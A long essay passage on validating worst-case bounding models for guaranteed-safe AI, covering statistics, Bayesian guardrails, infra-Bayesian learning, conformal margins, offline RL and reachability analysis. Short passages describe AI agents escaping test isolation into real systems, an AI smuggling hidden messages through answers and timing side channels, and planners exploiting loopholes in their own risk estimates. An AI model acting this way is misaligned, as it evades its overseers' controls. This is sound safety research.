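Suppose a team records 1,000 drives to find an upper limit on the average damage per drive. Consider two worlds that differ only in that, in one of them, one drive in every 100,000 causes an extra £10 million of damage, which raises the average by £100. In that world, 1,000 drives have a 99 per cent chance of including no such disaster, and the records then look the same as those from the safer world. A method that gives a correct limit in both worlds must therefore nearly always give a limit high enough for the worse one, even in the safer world.

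If the disaster costs £10 billion, the average rises by £100,000, and the disaster could be arbitrarily large. A method that works for every possible distribution therefore has to give an infinite upper limit on the average damage nearly every time. Bahadur and Savage proved a general version of this in 1956. A useful *lower* limit is possible, because leaving out the largest losses can only reduce the average, but a safety claim needs an upper limit.

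The argument also rules out an accurate estimate of the average damage, so it doesn't favor prediction, but it does show that a bound requires some knowledge of the worst case. Suppose the team measures harm as impact speed. A car braking from 20 m/s on a level road cannot hit anything faster than that. After 30,000 drives without a collision, the team can put the collision rate at no more than 1 in 10,000, and so the average impact speed at no more than 0.002 m/s.

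Limits on a single stop face a related problem. A range that is right for 95 per cent of all stops might be wrong for every stop on worn tyres just below freezing, if such stops make up less than 5 per cent of the total. The team may therefore want a range that is right 95 per cent of the time for each exact combination of temperature, tyre wear and speed. But these quantities vary continuously, so no test will have used the exact combination a car meets later. Unless the team assumes that similar conditions lead to similar stops, its tests provide no information about that combination, and a range guaranteed to be right that often has to be unbounded. Barber and colleagues start from this impossibility and look for weaker guarantees that data could support.

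A team can instead divide the conditions into groups beforehand and test each one. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as wet or dry and loaded or empty, make 1,024 groups. Bounding the violation rate at 5 per cent in every group takes 59 clean stops per group, or 60,416 in total. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 31 million. The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of groups, which doubles with each added condition. The number of trials needed to estimate a distribution grows with the number of outcomes in much the same way, so the bound loses the advantage it had when it concerned only one event.

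The groups also have to include the conditions of future use. Dalrymple and colleagues say that developers should assume conditions will change, because using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. Data from before a change can support a bound after it only with an argument that the bound still applies.

### Causes that nobody listed

A predictive model that leaves out a cause of crashes affecting one drive in 100,000 is still excellent, because it is right about the other 99,999, but the same omission makes a bounding model unsound. The omission is also hard to detect by testing, since there is a 74 per cent chance that 30,000 drives will include no such case. In this respect a bound is harder to get right than a prediction, because its makers have to think of everything that could matter.

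In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests that were supposed to keep them isolated. A model that allowed for every action an agent could take inside the test environment would still have been unsound if it omitted the environment's connection to outside systems.

Part of the discussion under Ammann's post concerns such an omission. She considers an AI that hides harmful messages in its solutions to problems, and proposes accepting a solution only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. When a reader asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, another commenter built on her proposal and suggested assuming that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than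 *N* bits, and letting people use the system no more than *N* times.

That would be a simple bound on something complicated, since it needs only one number and no theory of persuasion. But the same commenter listed what it leaves out, including drugs, disease, the time the AI takes to answer and the energy it uses. If an observer can tell eight delays apart, each use can convey four bits instead of one, so the AI reaches the limit in a quarter of the uses. The commenter also says that nobody knows a good value for *N*.

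Ammann hopes that AI systems will help people find gaps in a specification by generating surprising consequences of it or counterexamples to it. That should make lists of causes longer and better, but it cannot show that a list is complete. An assistant trained on the same textbooks the modellers learned from may also miss the same things.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, takes another approach in a reply to Hatfield-Dodds on the same page. He says a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a DNA synthesis machine would have to be unable to make any others. Nobody, he says, meant the machine to work out for itself which sequences are safe. The verifier then needs a model of the machine but no model of human biology. The board still has to judge each sequence, but anything it has not considered is forbidden, so an omission from the list makes the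 machine less useful but not less safe.

The problem of omitted causes then applies to the machine, which an attacker might open or modify. Dickson asks how anyone would know that a given machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann answers that proofs can be linked to machines cryptographically, but accepts that this depends on hardware nobody has tampered with. A list of the ways the machine could fail or be tampered with is probably easier to complete than a list of the ways DNA can hurt people, because the engineers who design the machine can remove things from it.

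### Small errors over many steps

For a model with an error rate of at most ε per step, Dalrymple and colleagues give a guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps, which shrinks quickly as n grows. With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, the guarantee is 37 per cent. A car that makes ten decisions a second reaches 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes.

Even the 37 per cent depends on what ε means. If the model is wrong at exactly one step on every drive, and that step is equally likely to be any of the 10,000, each step has a 0.0001 probability of error, as the formula requires, but no drive is free of errors. If the model is instead wrong throughout one drive in 10,000 and right on all the others, each step has the same probability of error, but 99.99 per cent of drives are free of errors. The formula is valid only if ε is a limit on the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been none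 so far*, and a team does not measure that chance by simply counting the share of wrong steps in its records.

A team also has to establish the limit on ε. By the zero-violation formula, supporting a limit of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 steps without an error, or three drives of 10,000 steps. Three complete drives without harm would directly support a success rate of at least 37 per cent, the same figure that this ε gives. Guaranteeing 99 per cent requires an ε of about one in a million, which takes 3 million clean steps, or about 300 drives, and 300 complete drives without harm would again support 99 per cent directly. Bounding ε therefore saves no data when ε comes only from tests of the plan itself. It helps when engineers can reuse the single-step data for other plans or derive ε from something they know about the system. Reused data must also cover the steps that a new plan will take,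 and a planner may favour exactly those steps on which the model is wrong.

The formula is cautious in one way, because it treats every error in the model as harmful. If only one error in a hundred is harmful, and the rest are harmless, like an unexpectedly short stop on fresh tyres, the 37 per cent becomes 99 per cent. But then the team has to show which errors are harmless, and it will have seen few of them.

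Critics also say that guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough. In one design she describes, the verifier only has to show over the next two steps that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety. For two steps, the formula gives 99.98 per cent. But 10,000 steps contain 5,000 such pairs, and 0.9998 to the power of 5,000 is again 37 per cent. Shorter periods therefore help only if something changes between them. For example, the system can take new measurements, notice that the model has been wrong and switch to the backup in time, which reduces the chance that an error does harm.

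The same arithmetic applies to people who make repeated attempts. Dickson considers an estimate that a DNA machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time, and finds it much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. Ammann calls the choice between certainty and estimates a false dichotomy, and she is right that one can prove a probability is below a limit. But if the limit is 1 per cent, an attacker may have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 300. The limit therefore has to be very low to protect against a persistent attacker, and tests cannot support very low limits.

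The formula also leaves out the possibility that the model is persistently wrong. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the modellers have left out something that will cause harm, the guarantee can't exceed 95 per cent, whatever the value of ε or the number of steps. Repeating the same tests doesn't reduce that chance if they could never have revealed the omission.

### When a bound is easier

A physical limit can replace many trials. A 1,500 kg car moving at 20 m/s has 300,000 joules of kinetic energy, and if it is braking on a level road, it can't bring more than that to a collision. This holds regardless of the driver, the weather or the state of the tyres. The limit does have conditions, because a car can gain energy if it rolls downhill or its engine is still pulling, but they are few and engineers know them. An accurate prediction of the energy in a particular collision would need all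 the details that the limit leaves out.

Monotone effects also make a bound easier to validate than an accurate prediction. An effect is monotone if more of the cause always pushes the result in the same direction, as when less grip always means a longer stop. If each of the ten yes-or-no conditions makes braking worse whatever the other nine are, the worst stops happen when all ten are present. The team can then make 59 stops under that one combination instead of 60,416 across all 1,024 combinations. A predictive model still needs data from all of those combinations, because it has to be accurate in the mild cases too.

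The team has to know that the effects are monotone, and intuition can mislead it. Worn tyres often grip a dry road better than new ones and a wet road worse, so neither is the worst case on every surface. Harm that depends on timing, as with the cyclist at the crossing line, is not monotone either.

A bound is also easier to validate if the safety claim depends on only a few quantities. The claim about the stationary obstacle needs only the lower end of one interval, and Omohundro's DNA machine needs a comparison with a list. In both cases the modeller can leave out most of the world because it can't affect the answer. Designers can sometimes create this condition by fencing off a track or cutting a connection, though they then have to show that the separation holds.

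Like Dalrymple, Ammann favours well-understood fields that are not mainly chaotic, such as supply chains and electricity grids. She considers the approach less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out. Suppose each of a million households has a 1 per cent chance of boiling a 2-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. If they act independently, about 10,000 kettles are on, and the total load is almost certain to be below 21 megawatts, although nobody can predict what any one household will do. The bound fails at half-time in a popular football match, when many households boil kettles at once. Without any assumption about behaviour, the limit is 2,000 megawatts, the load if all million kettles are on.

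Ammann thinks the approach is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. The first commenter on her post complains that advocates use closed, well-understood areas to argue that guarantees are feasible, but use the dangers of current and near-future AI to argue that they are necessary. Dickson gives the example of a model that would have to determine whether a chatbot's answer could spread misinformation. The user might post the answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller would not know whose minds the model had to include.

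## Can a bounding model be learned from data with its validity built in?

In the examples so far, people chose an envelope and then tested it. A learning algorithm can instead build the envelope from data so that its designers can prove it contains the truth, at least with some stated probability. The proof replaces testing only as far as its assumptions hold, so validators have to check those instead.

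### The most cautious theory that the data allow

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that runs before each action. The system starts with a list of theories, each of which has a prior probability and gives probabilities for observations and for harm. As data arrive, the system uses Bayes' rule to update each theory's prior to a posterior probability. To judge an action, it looks for a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high risk of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its bound.

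Suppose a car is considering whether to wait a second before braking, and it has three theories about the road:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of a collision if the car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 2% |
| Damp | 9% | 30% |
| Icy | 1% | 100% |

The average over the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, is 5.5 per cent. The paper's first rule multiplies the two columns and picks the theory with the largest product. That is the damp theory, so the bound is 30 per cent.

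Bengio and colleagues prove that this bound is eventually high enough if the observations are independent draws from one source and the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, *p*. Let *h* be the true theory's risk of harm and *h′* the chosen theory's. The chosen theory has the largest product of posterior and risk, and its posterior is at most *p*, so *p* × *h′* ≥ *p* × *h*, and therefore *h′* ≥ *h*. The proof does not show how much data this takes. If the road in the example is icy, the car does not have enough yet, because the bound is 30 per cent and the true risk is 100 per cent.

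Observations during a drive are not independent, because each depends on what the car did before. The paper handles this dependence with the argument about the gambler who bets against a correct model. One divided by the true theory's posterior cannot grow on average, so with at least 95 per cent probability the posterior never falls below a twentieth of the prior.

The second rule keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. The bound is the highest risk under any theory it keeps. In the example, the bound is 100 per cent for α = 0.005, 30 per cent for α = 0.05 and 2 per cent for α = 0.1. If α is below 5 per cent of the true theory's prior, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the bound is never below the true risk, at any moment or for any action.

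Lengthening the list makes it more likely to contain the true theory, but it also lowers each theory's prior and so the permitted α. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α has to be below about 0.00005. With a million, it has to be below 0.00000005. A theory that gives each observation half the probability the true theory gives it drops out after about 15 observations in the first case and 25 in the second, so a longer list requires few extra observations if the data distinguish the theories. But a theory that predicts the same data as the true one and differs only in predicting that some untried action is harmful never drops out. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem.

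They tested the rules on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action had an unknown average reward, and any reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the run, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated risk exceeded a limit. Over 10,000 runs, the guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior average.

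Even a guardrail that knew the true risks let many runs end in an explosion when the limit was a 10 per cent risk per action. If every action had a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93 per cent.

The researchers also recorded how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. For large α, this happened much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but the high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50 per cent, the bound was usually too low at the same α values. Anyone who validates a learned bound by counting how often it holds should count separately for dangerous actions.

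The theorems assume that one theory on the list is exactly right. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and two theories, one that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time, say, and the other 30 per cent. The posterior swings infinitely often between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. If heads means harm, the bound will repeatedly be 30 per cent, while the real risk is 50 per cent. With independent data, the posterior generally concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the data, but those may still be badly wrong about a harm that rarely appears in the data.

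Theories can also differ about what the records mean. One might predict when harm occurs and another when somebody records it. The data cannot distinguish them as long as the recording works, so a small α keeps both on the list. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt even though the data contain no examples of tampering.

### Relying on an honest predictor instead

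LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, has since set out a different argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictive AI model that learns to approximate the posterior average itself, which is 5.5 per cent in the road example. A guardrail withholds an answer if the model estimates that releasing that answer would raise the risk of harm too much compared with giving no answer.

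The argument is that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. The training data distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so the predictor has to explain what people say instead of learning to imitate it. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. To cause a serious harm that takes many steps, the predictor would have to underestimate the risk in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in training pushes it to do so.

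The central theorem says that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training error, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. The paper illustrates why *R* should be small with a hypothetical chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical turns for each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given misjudgment, and the misjudgments were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this estimate does, and without it the share could be much larger. A predictor that has failed to learn that flattery can harm vulnerable people might make all 10,000 misjudgments for that one reason.

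The paper's argument concerns hidden goals, so it does not cover such a mistake if the cause is too little data or computing power. The paper also measures safety relative to the posterior. If the data contain no sign that a road can be icy, an honest predictor will leave out ice too, and the theorem will still hold. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant dangers.

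Neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice. The paper proposes training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small but, as with an envelope, finding none would not prove it. LawZero's announcement (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### Learning which sets of distributions apply

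Bengio and colleagues' 2024 method needs one theory that is exactly right. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making developed by Vanessa Kosoy and others, has a weaker requirement. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every action, and the hypothesis is true if the real distribution always lies in the set. The learner chooses actions by their worst expected result over the set, without trying to predict where in the set the real distribution lies.

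*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies the simplest setting, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees the outcome. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights. Residents of one district drive to either the beach or the cinema, and the roads to both cross a third road. The total number of leisure trips is constant on average and can be learned, but the split between beach and cinema changes unpredictably and may depend on the lights.

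Suppose leisure trips make up 0.8 units of traffic and the crossing road carries 0.2. In Kosoy's formula for waiting time, lights that are red and green for 30 seconds each give a cost of 9, however the residents split between the beach and the cinema. Lights that are red for 20 seconds on the beach road and 40 on the cinema road give a cost of 6 when everyone goes to the beach and 14 when everyone goes to the cinema. A worst-case planner chooses the even setting. The lights that favour the beach road would be better on average if everyone went to the beach on more than five days in eight and to the cinema on the rest, but the model includes no probability for that.

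Kosoy measures success by regret, the shortfall from a benchmark. The benchmark is the worst-case result that an agent could guarantee by taking the best action if it knew the true credal sets from the start. In the traffic example, her algorithm's total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of days, so four times as many days about doubles the total and halves the daily average. When there is a clear gap between the best option and the rest, total regret grows only logarithmically. An agent can meet this benchmark and still do much worse than it could have done with better predictions.

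Appel and Kosoy (2025) extend the approach to tasks with many steps in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. For a task with *H* steps, *S* states and *A* actions, repeated *T* times, their regret bound grows as *H*√(*S*³*AT*), ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew with the two-thirds power of *T*. For a million repetitions, ignoring all other factors, the new bound is 1,000 and the previous one is 10,000. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match the square-root growth.

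Several of the hypotheses can be true at once, since a wide set and a narrow set may both contain reality. Appel and Kosoy point out that an algorithm with low regret against every hypothesis will do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Designers can therefore include wide sets as a fallback without settling for the guarantees those sets give. The algorithm still has to learn how the sets relate to the data, as *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) stresses in a comparison with related methods that give the learner its credal set in advance.

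Appel and Kosoy measure the distance between an estimate and a hypothesis in one direction only. The distance is zero whenever the hypothesis allows everything the estimate allows. This is a learner's counterpart of one-sided validation, but a zero distance doesn't rule out an over-optimistic estimate. Suppose a hypothesis allows a detector to miss between 0 and 10 per cent of obstacles, and the learner estimates 2 per cent from recent drives. The distance is zero, but if the detector starts to miss 10 per cent, the estimate is much too low. Appel and Kosoy therefore need a separate limit on how over-optimistic an estimate can be, and they note that a learner that only averages past outcomes may not meet it.

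Low regret is also the wrong guarantee for a safety case, because it limits only the total shortfall over many attempts, and a crash on the first day can fall within that limit. Kosoy's algorithm builds on a standard method that picks the action with the best result still possible given the data. The algorithm assumes the worst outcome within each credal set, but it also assumes that the true credal sets are the most favorable ones the data allow. Exploring this way is efficient for traffic lights but dangerous for a car approaching an obstacle.

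### Experiments with a trapped option

In the workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) turned the theory into a working agent for small problems. Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning to act from rewards.

Their agent does not simply condition each distribution in a credal set on what it observes, because that can make a worst-case planner abandon a good plan. Take the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue. Suppose a person wins if the ball is green, and if it isn't, she wins by having bet correctly on red or blue. Planning ahead, she should bet on blue, because green or blue has a probability of exactly two thirds, while red or green may have only one third. Now she learns that the ball is not green. If she conditions each distribution separately, red has a probability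 of at least one third and blue may have none, so she switches to red. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping, for each distribution, the amount she would have won on green. That amount exactly offsets the uncertainty about blue, so her original plan stays best. (Updating credal sets has other pitfalls, and some sets even widen as data arrive.)

In the first experiment, the agent knew only that one option paid off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step. The agent always chose the second option, which guarantees a payoff probability of at least 0.4. It would have done so even after many successes with the first, since an adversary could be using them to lure it into switching. In the worst case, its choice falls short of the better option by 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent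 that always chooses the first option. The researchers compared it with classical Bayesian agents, each certain that the probabilities were at one corner of the allowed region. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second option.

The agent had more to learn in the second experiment. One option gave 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the option more likely to give a point also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with an estimate of that probability. The table shows the results for agents that always took the option they rated best.

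| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 choices and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each time an agent chose the trapped option. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up 0.4 points at almost every step. Going by the table, the Bayesian agent lost about 15 points per run on average to rare catastrophes, much less than the 39.6 the infra-Bayesian agent lost through caution. Caution would be the better choice only if a catastrophe lost an agent more than about 2,600 points, or if the Bayesian agent's estimate of the risk might be badly wrong. That estimate was badly wrong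 in the third row, which is the argument for leaving the risk unquantified.

The cautious agent also could not learn that it was in a safe world, because choosing the untrapped option gave it no evidence about the trap. A bounding model that steers a system away from a danger prevents the system from collecting the data that could show the danger isn't there.

Because the hypotheses contained the real worlds by construction, this experiment tested the decision rule but not its main assumption. The researchers report that their agent is limited to small problems with a finite number of outcomes, and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

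### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction needs no list of theories. It takes any predictive model, even a poor one, and turns it into a bounding model by adding a margin based on the errors the model made on fresh data. For stopping distances it has four steps:

1. Train a model on some recorded stops.
2. Use it to predict *n* other stops, and note by how much each real stop was longer than predicted.
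3. Sort these errors and, for 95 per cent coverage, take the one whose rank is 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. Add this error to every future prediction.

With 99 test stops, the margin is the 95th smallest error, which is the fifth largest. If that is 9 m, a predicted stop of 28.6 m becomes a bound of 37.6 m. The next stop has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within its bound. This assumes only that the next stop is exchangeable with the test stops, meaning that every order in which the 100 stops could have occurred is equally likely. The next stop's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, and it can exceed the margin only if it is one of the five largest.

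With 19 test stops, the margin is the largest error, and the conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of test stops a team might have drawn. The team's own margin has a 38 per cent chance of covering less than 95 per cent of future stops, and a 14 per cent chance of covering less than 90 per cent. Wilks's formula requires 59 stops to support a 5 per cent limit, which reduces the first of these chances to 5 per cent. Neither method guarantees coverage for every road condition separately, which is impossible without further assumptions.

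A world model predicts many steps, and a plan is safe only if the bounds hold at all of them. If a team calculates a separate margin for each of 100 steps and splits the permitted 5 per cent of errors equally among them, each step needs 99.95 per cent coverage, which takes at least 1,999 recorded drives. The team can instead divide the error at each step by the typical error at that step, and score each drive by its largest scaled error. The margin for the whole drive then needs as few as 19 drives. Steps within a drive may depend on one another in any way, as long as the drives are exchangeable.

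The guarantee weakens when conditions change. Suppose 1 per cent of the test stops were on ice, and all of those exceeded the margin, as did about 4 per cent of the others, so coverage is 95 per cent. If a cold winter raises the share of icy stops to 21 per cent and changes nothing else, coverage falls to about 76 per cent. In general, coverage can fall by as much as the largest change in the probability of any one event, which here is the 20-percentage-point rise in the share of icy stops.

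If the team knows the new share of ice, it can correct for the change by weighting each icy test stop 21 times as heavily as before and every other stop about 0.8 times as heavily. If only one of the 99 test stops was icy, the margin then depends almost entirely on that stop. If none was, the team cannot get a margin from the data. The team also has to learn from outside the test data which conditions have changed and by how much.

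### What a planner does to a learned model

A planner changes the conditions every time it uses the model, because it decides which situations come up. Its search also tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic, and this tendency grows stronger as the search widens.

Suppose a planner compares equally good plans using a model that is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. The model overrates the best-looking of ten plans by about 15 points on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 32. Searching more plans increases the overestimate even though the model is the same.

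A bound that is valid only on average does not prevent this. Suppose a car has 1,000 possible manoeuvres, of which 900 are dangerous, and its bounds are too low for 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. The verifier then passes 45 dangerous manoeuvres. If the bounds are narrow enough to pass 60 of the 100 safe ones, 43 per cent of the manoeuvres that pass are dangerous. If risky manoeuvres save time, a planner that picks the fastest one that passes will choose a dangerous one more than 43 per cent of the time.

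A conformal margin calculated on ordinary drives has the same weakness. A team could recalculate it on the planner's own drives, but the new margin would change which plans pass, so the planner would select different drives. Bengio and colleagues (2024) leave open how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the estimate of its own risk. Their bound, a maximum over theories, holds for all actions at once, but only if the system calculates it exactly. They expect to approximate it with a neural network, whose errors an agent could exploit.

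### Paying for doubt

Offline reinforcement learning deals with this problem directly. An algorithm has to find a good plan from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything out, so no new data corrects the model when a plan leads outside the recorded situations. Two methods from 2020, MOReL and MOPO, became standard. Both train several neural networks to predict the next state and penalize the planner for going where the predictions are unreliable.

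MOReL divides situations into known ones, where the networks agree, and unknown ones, where they don't. In its model, any plan that enters an unknown situation ends there with a large penalty. MOPO subtracts a penalty at every step, in proportion to an estimate of the model's error. If a plan's penalties add up to at least the amount by which the model could overestimate its value, the plan's penalized value is a lower bound on its real value. The penalties must be large enough for every plan the planner could choose.

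The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works. The penalty for each plan is larger than the model's real error.

| Plan | Value in the model | Penalty | Pessimistic value | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | 70 | 5 | 65 | 68 |
| Rarely driven short cut | 90 | 40 | 50 | 85 |
| Manoeuvre absent from the data | 120 | 95 | 25 | 30 |

The penalty raises the planner's score from 30 to 68, because the planner takes the familiar route instead of the unrecorded manoeuvre. The short cut would have scored 85, though, which is 17 points more than the familiar route. If the team halves all the penalties to make the planner less conservative, the pessimistic values become 67.5, 70 and 72.5, and the planner chooses the unrecorded manoeuvre again.

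The loss from planning pessimistically has a limit. The chosen plan's real value is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the pessimistic value of any other plan. That in turn is at least the other plan's real value minus twice that plan's penalty. So if the recordings cover the best plan well, its penalty is small and the planner loses little, however poor the model is elsewhere. Collecting data on plans that nobody would want to use doesn't reduce the loss.

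All of this depends on penalties that are large enough. MOPO proves its guarantee for a penalty at least as large as the model's error, but in practice it uses the networks' own uncertainty estimates, which carry no such guarantee. Disagreement between networks can also understate the error, because networks trained on the same recordings share the same gaps. If every recording comes from a dry road, they may all confidently predict a dry-road stop on ice.

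RAMBO, a successor from 2022, doesn't estimate error. It trains the model to make the planner's results as bad as possible while still fitting the recordings, and trains the planner against that model. This is close to planning for the worst case over a credal set of all the models that fit the recordings. The designers have to choose how closely a model must fit instead of how large a penalty to use, and a model that fits recordings from dry roads can still be wrong about ice.

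A validator therefore has to check the error estimate on the plans the planner prefers. The team can run those plans under controlled conditions and count how often the actual outcome is worse than the pessimistic value. The team has to run new tests if it retrains the planner or the model.

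## How does too wide a model become useless?

A verifier can approve a plan only if it is safe in every case that the model allows, so adding a case can rule out plans but never make new ones acceptable. For a braking car, adding a lower deceleration to the model reduces the highest speed that can be proved safe. A car with 50 m of visible road, travelling at speed *v* and braking at deceleration *a*, stops in time if *v*²/(2*a*) is at most 50. The highest provably safe speed is therefore √(2 × *a*ₘᵢₙ × 50), where *a*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest deceleration in the model.

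| Lowest deceleration | What the model allows for | Highest provably safe speed | Time to drive 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | The original interval | 20 m/s | 8 minutes |
| 3 m/s² | Packed snow | 17.3 m/s | 10 minutes |
| 1 m/s² | Ice | 10 m/s | 17 minutes |
| 0.1 m/s² | Almost no brakes | 3.2 m/s | 53 minutes |
| 0 | Brake failure | 0 | The car never leaves |

However rare ice is, a model that doesn't record the weather limits the car to 10 m/s, even on a dry day in July when it could stop in 12.5 m. Raising the upper end of the interval from 8 to 12 m/s² does no harm, because it leaves the whole table unchanged.

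The last row is awkward because any car's brakes can fail. A model that leaves out brake failure is unsound, and one that includes it without limiting its probability is vacuous. The team can avoid both problems by capping the probability. If the specification tolerates one failure to stop per 100,000 obstacles, and the model caps brake failure at one per million stops, the verifier can approve 20 m/s again. But the team then needs evidence for the cap, and getting it from testing alone would take about three million stops without a brake failure.

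The makers of these envelopes choose how wide they are at first, but an envelope can widen later while a verifier calculates with it or a system updates it on new evidence.

### Boxes that grow at every step

A verifier that follows a system over many steps has to store the set of states the system could be in. The exact set can have a complicated shape, so many programs store a box instead, which is one range for each variable. The box contains some states that the system can't reach, and the next step starts from those too. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* describes this overestimate, called the wrapping effect, and notes that the computed set can grow exponentially with the number of steps while the exact set stays bounded and small.

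The standard example comes from the mathematician Ramon Moore. In the version in *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), a square with sides of 0.1 circles around a point and turns as it goes, like a horse on a carousel. Enclosing a square turned by an angle θ in an upright box multiplies its width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is √2 for a 45° turn. If the program draws a new box around the previous one after each of ten such turns, the width grows by a factor of (√2)¹⁰ = 32, from 0.1 to 3.2, while the real square is still 0.1 wide.

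Taking smaller steps makes this worse. A full circle in eight steps of 45° multiplies the width by 16, but a full circle in 360 steps of 1° multiplies it by about 480. As the steps shrink, the factor approaches *e*^(2π), or about 535. An engineer who shortens the steps to catch harm that occurs between them can therefore end up with a much wider envelope.

Wrapping can even make a stable system look unstable. Suppose each step turns the square by 45° and shrinks it by 20 per cent. After ten steps the real square has about a tenth of its original width, but the box has grown by a factor of 0.8 × 1.41 = 1.13 at each step and is 3.4 times as wide as the original square.

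A car on a bend has the same problem. Suppose the model bounds the car's position to a strip 4 m long and 0.4 m wide, with the long side in the direction of travel. If the road bends to 45° from the map's axes and the program encloses the strip in a box aligned with those axes, each side of the box is (4 + 0.4)/√2 = 3.1 m. Measured across the road, that box is 4.4 m wide. A typical lane is about 3.5 m wide, so the verifier can no longer prove that the car is in its lane.

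In straight-line braking, a box doesn't exaggerate the worst case. After one second, the car that has travelled farthest is also still going fastest, since both result from braking at 4 m/s², so the worst corner of the box is a state the car can reach. The worst case becomes too pessimistic when a box combines bad values of two variables that no real car has together.

When a neural network controls the system, its commands depend on the estimated state and the estimate depends on the commands. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) points out that interval errors can compound significantly in such a loop. Programs can limit this error growth by splitting the set into many small boxes or using shapes that turn with the system, but both take computing power. In Moore's example, the number of boxes needed for a given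 precision keeps rising with time. Shapes such as zonotopes, which can have many slanted sides, tend to become more complicated at every step, so programs simplify them now and then. *RAZeR* (2026) notes that wrapping returns if the program repeatedly simplifies them into boxes.

### One unknown with many worst cases

Suppose a drive crosses a cold pass and then a hot valley, and nobody knows how hard the tyre rubber is. Call the hardness θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hard rubber grips badly in the cold, so the probability of a crash on the pass is 0.1θ. Soft rubber grips badly in the heat, so the probability of a crash in the valley, if the car gets there, is 0.1(1 − θ).

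The car has one set of tyres, so θ is the same on both stretches, and the probability of a crash on the whole drive is 0.1 − 0.01θ(1 − θ), which is never more than 0.10. If the verifier instead takes the worst case on each stretch separately, it uses θ = 1 on the pass and θ = 0 in the valley, and calculates a crash probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. A specification that allows a probability of at most 0.15 would then reject the drive, even though no car's tyres are both completely hard and completely soft.

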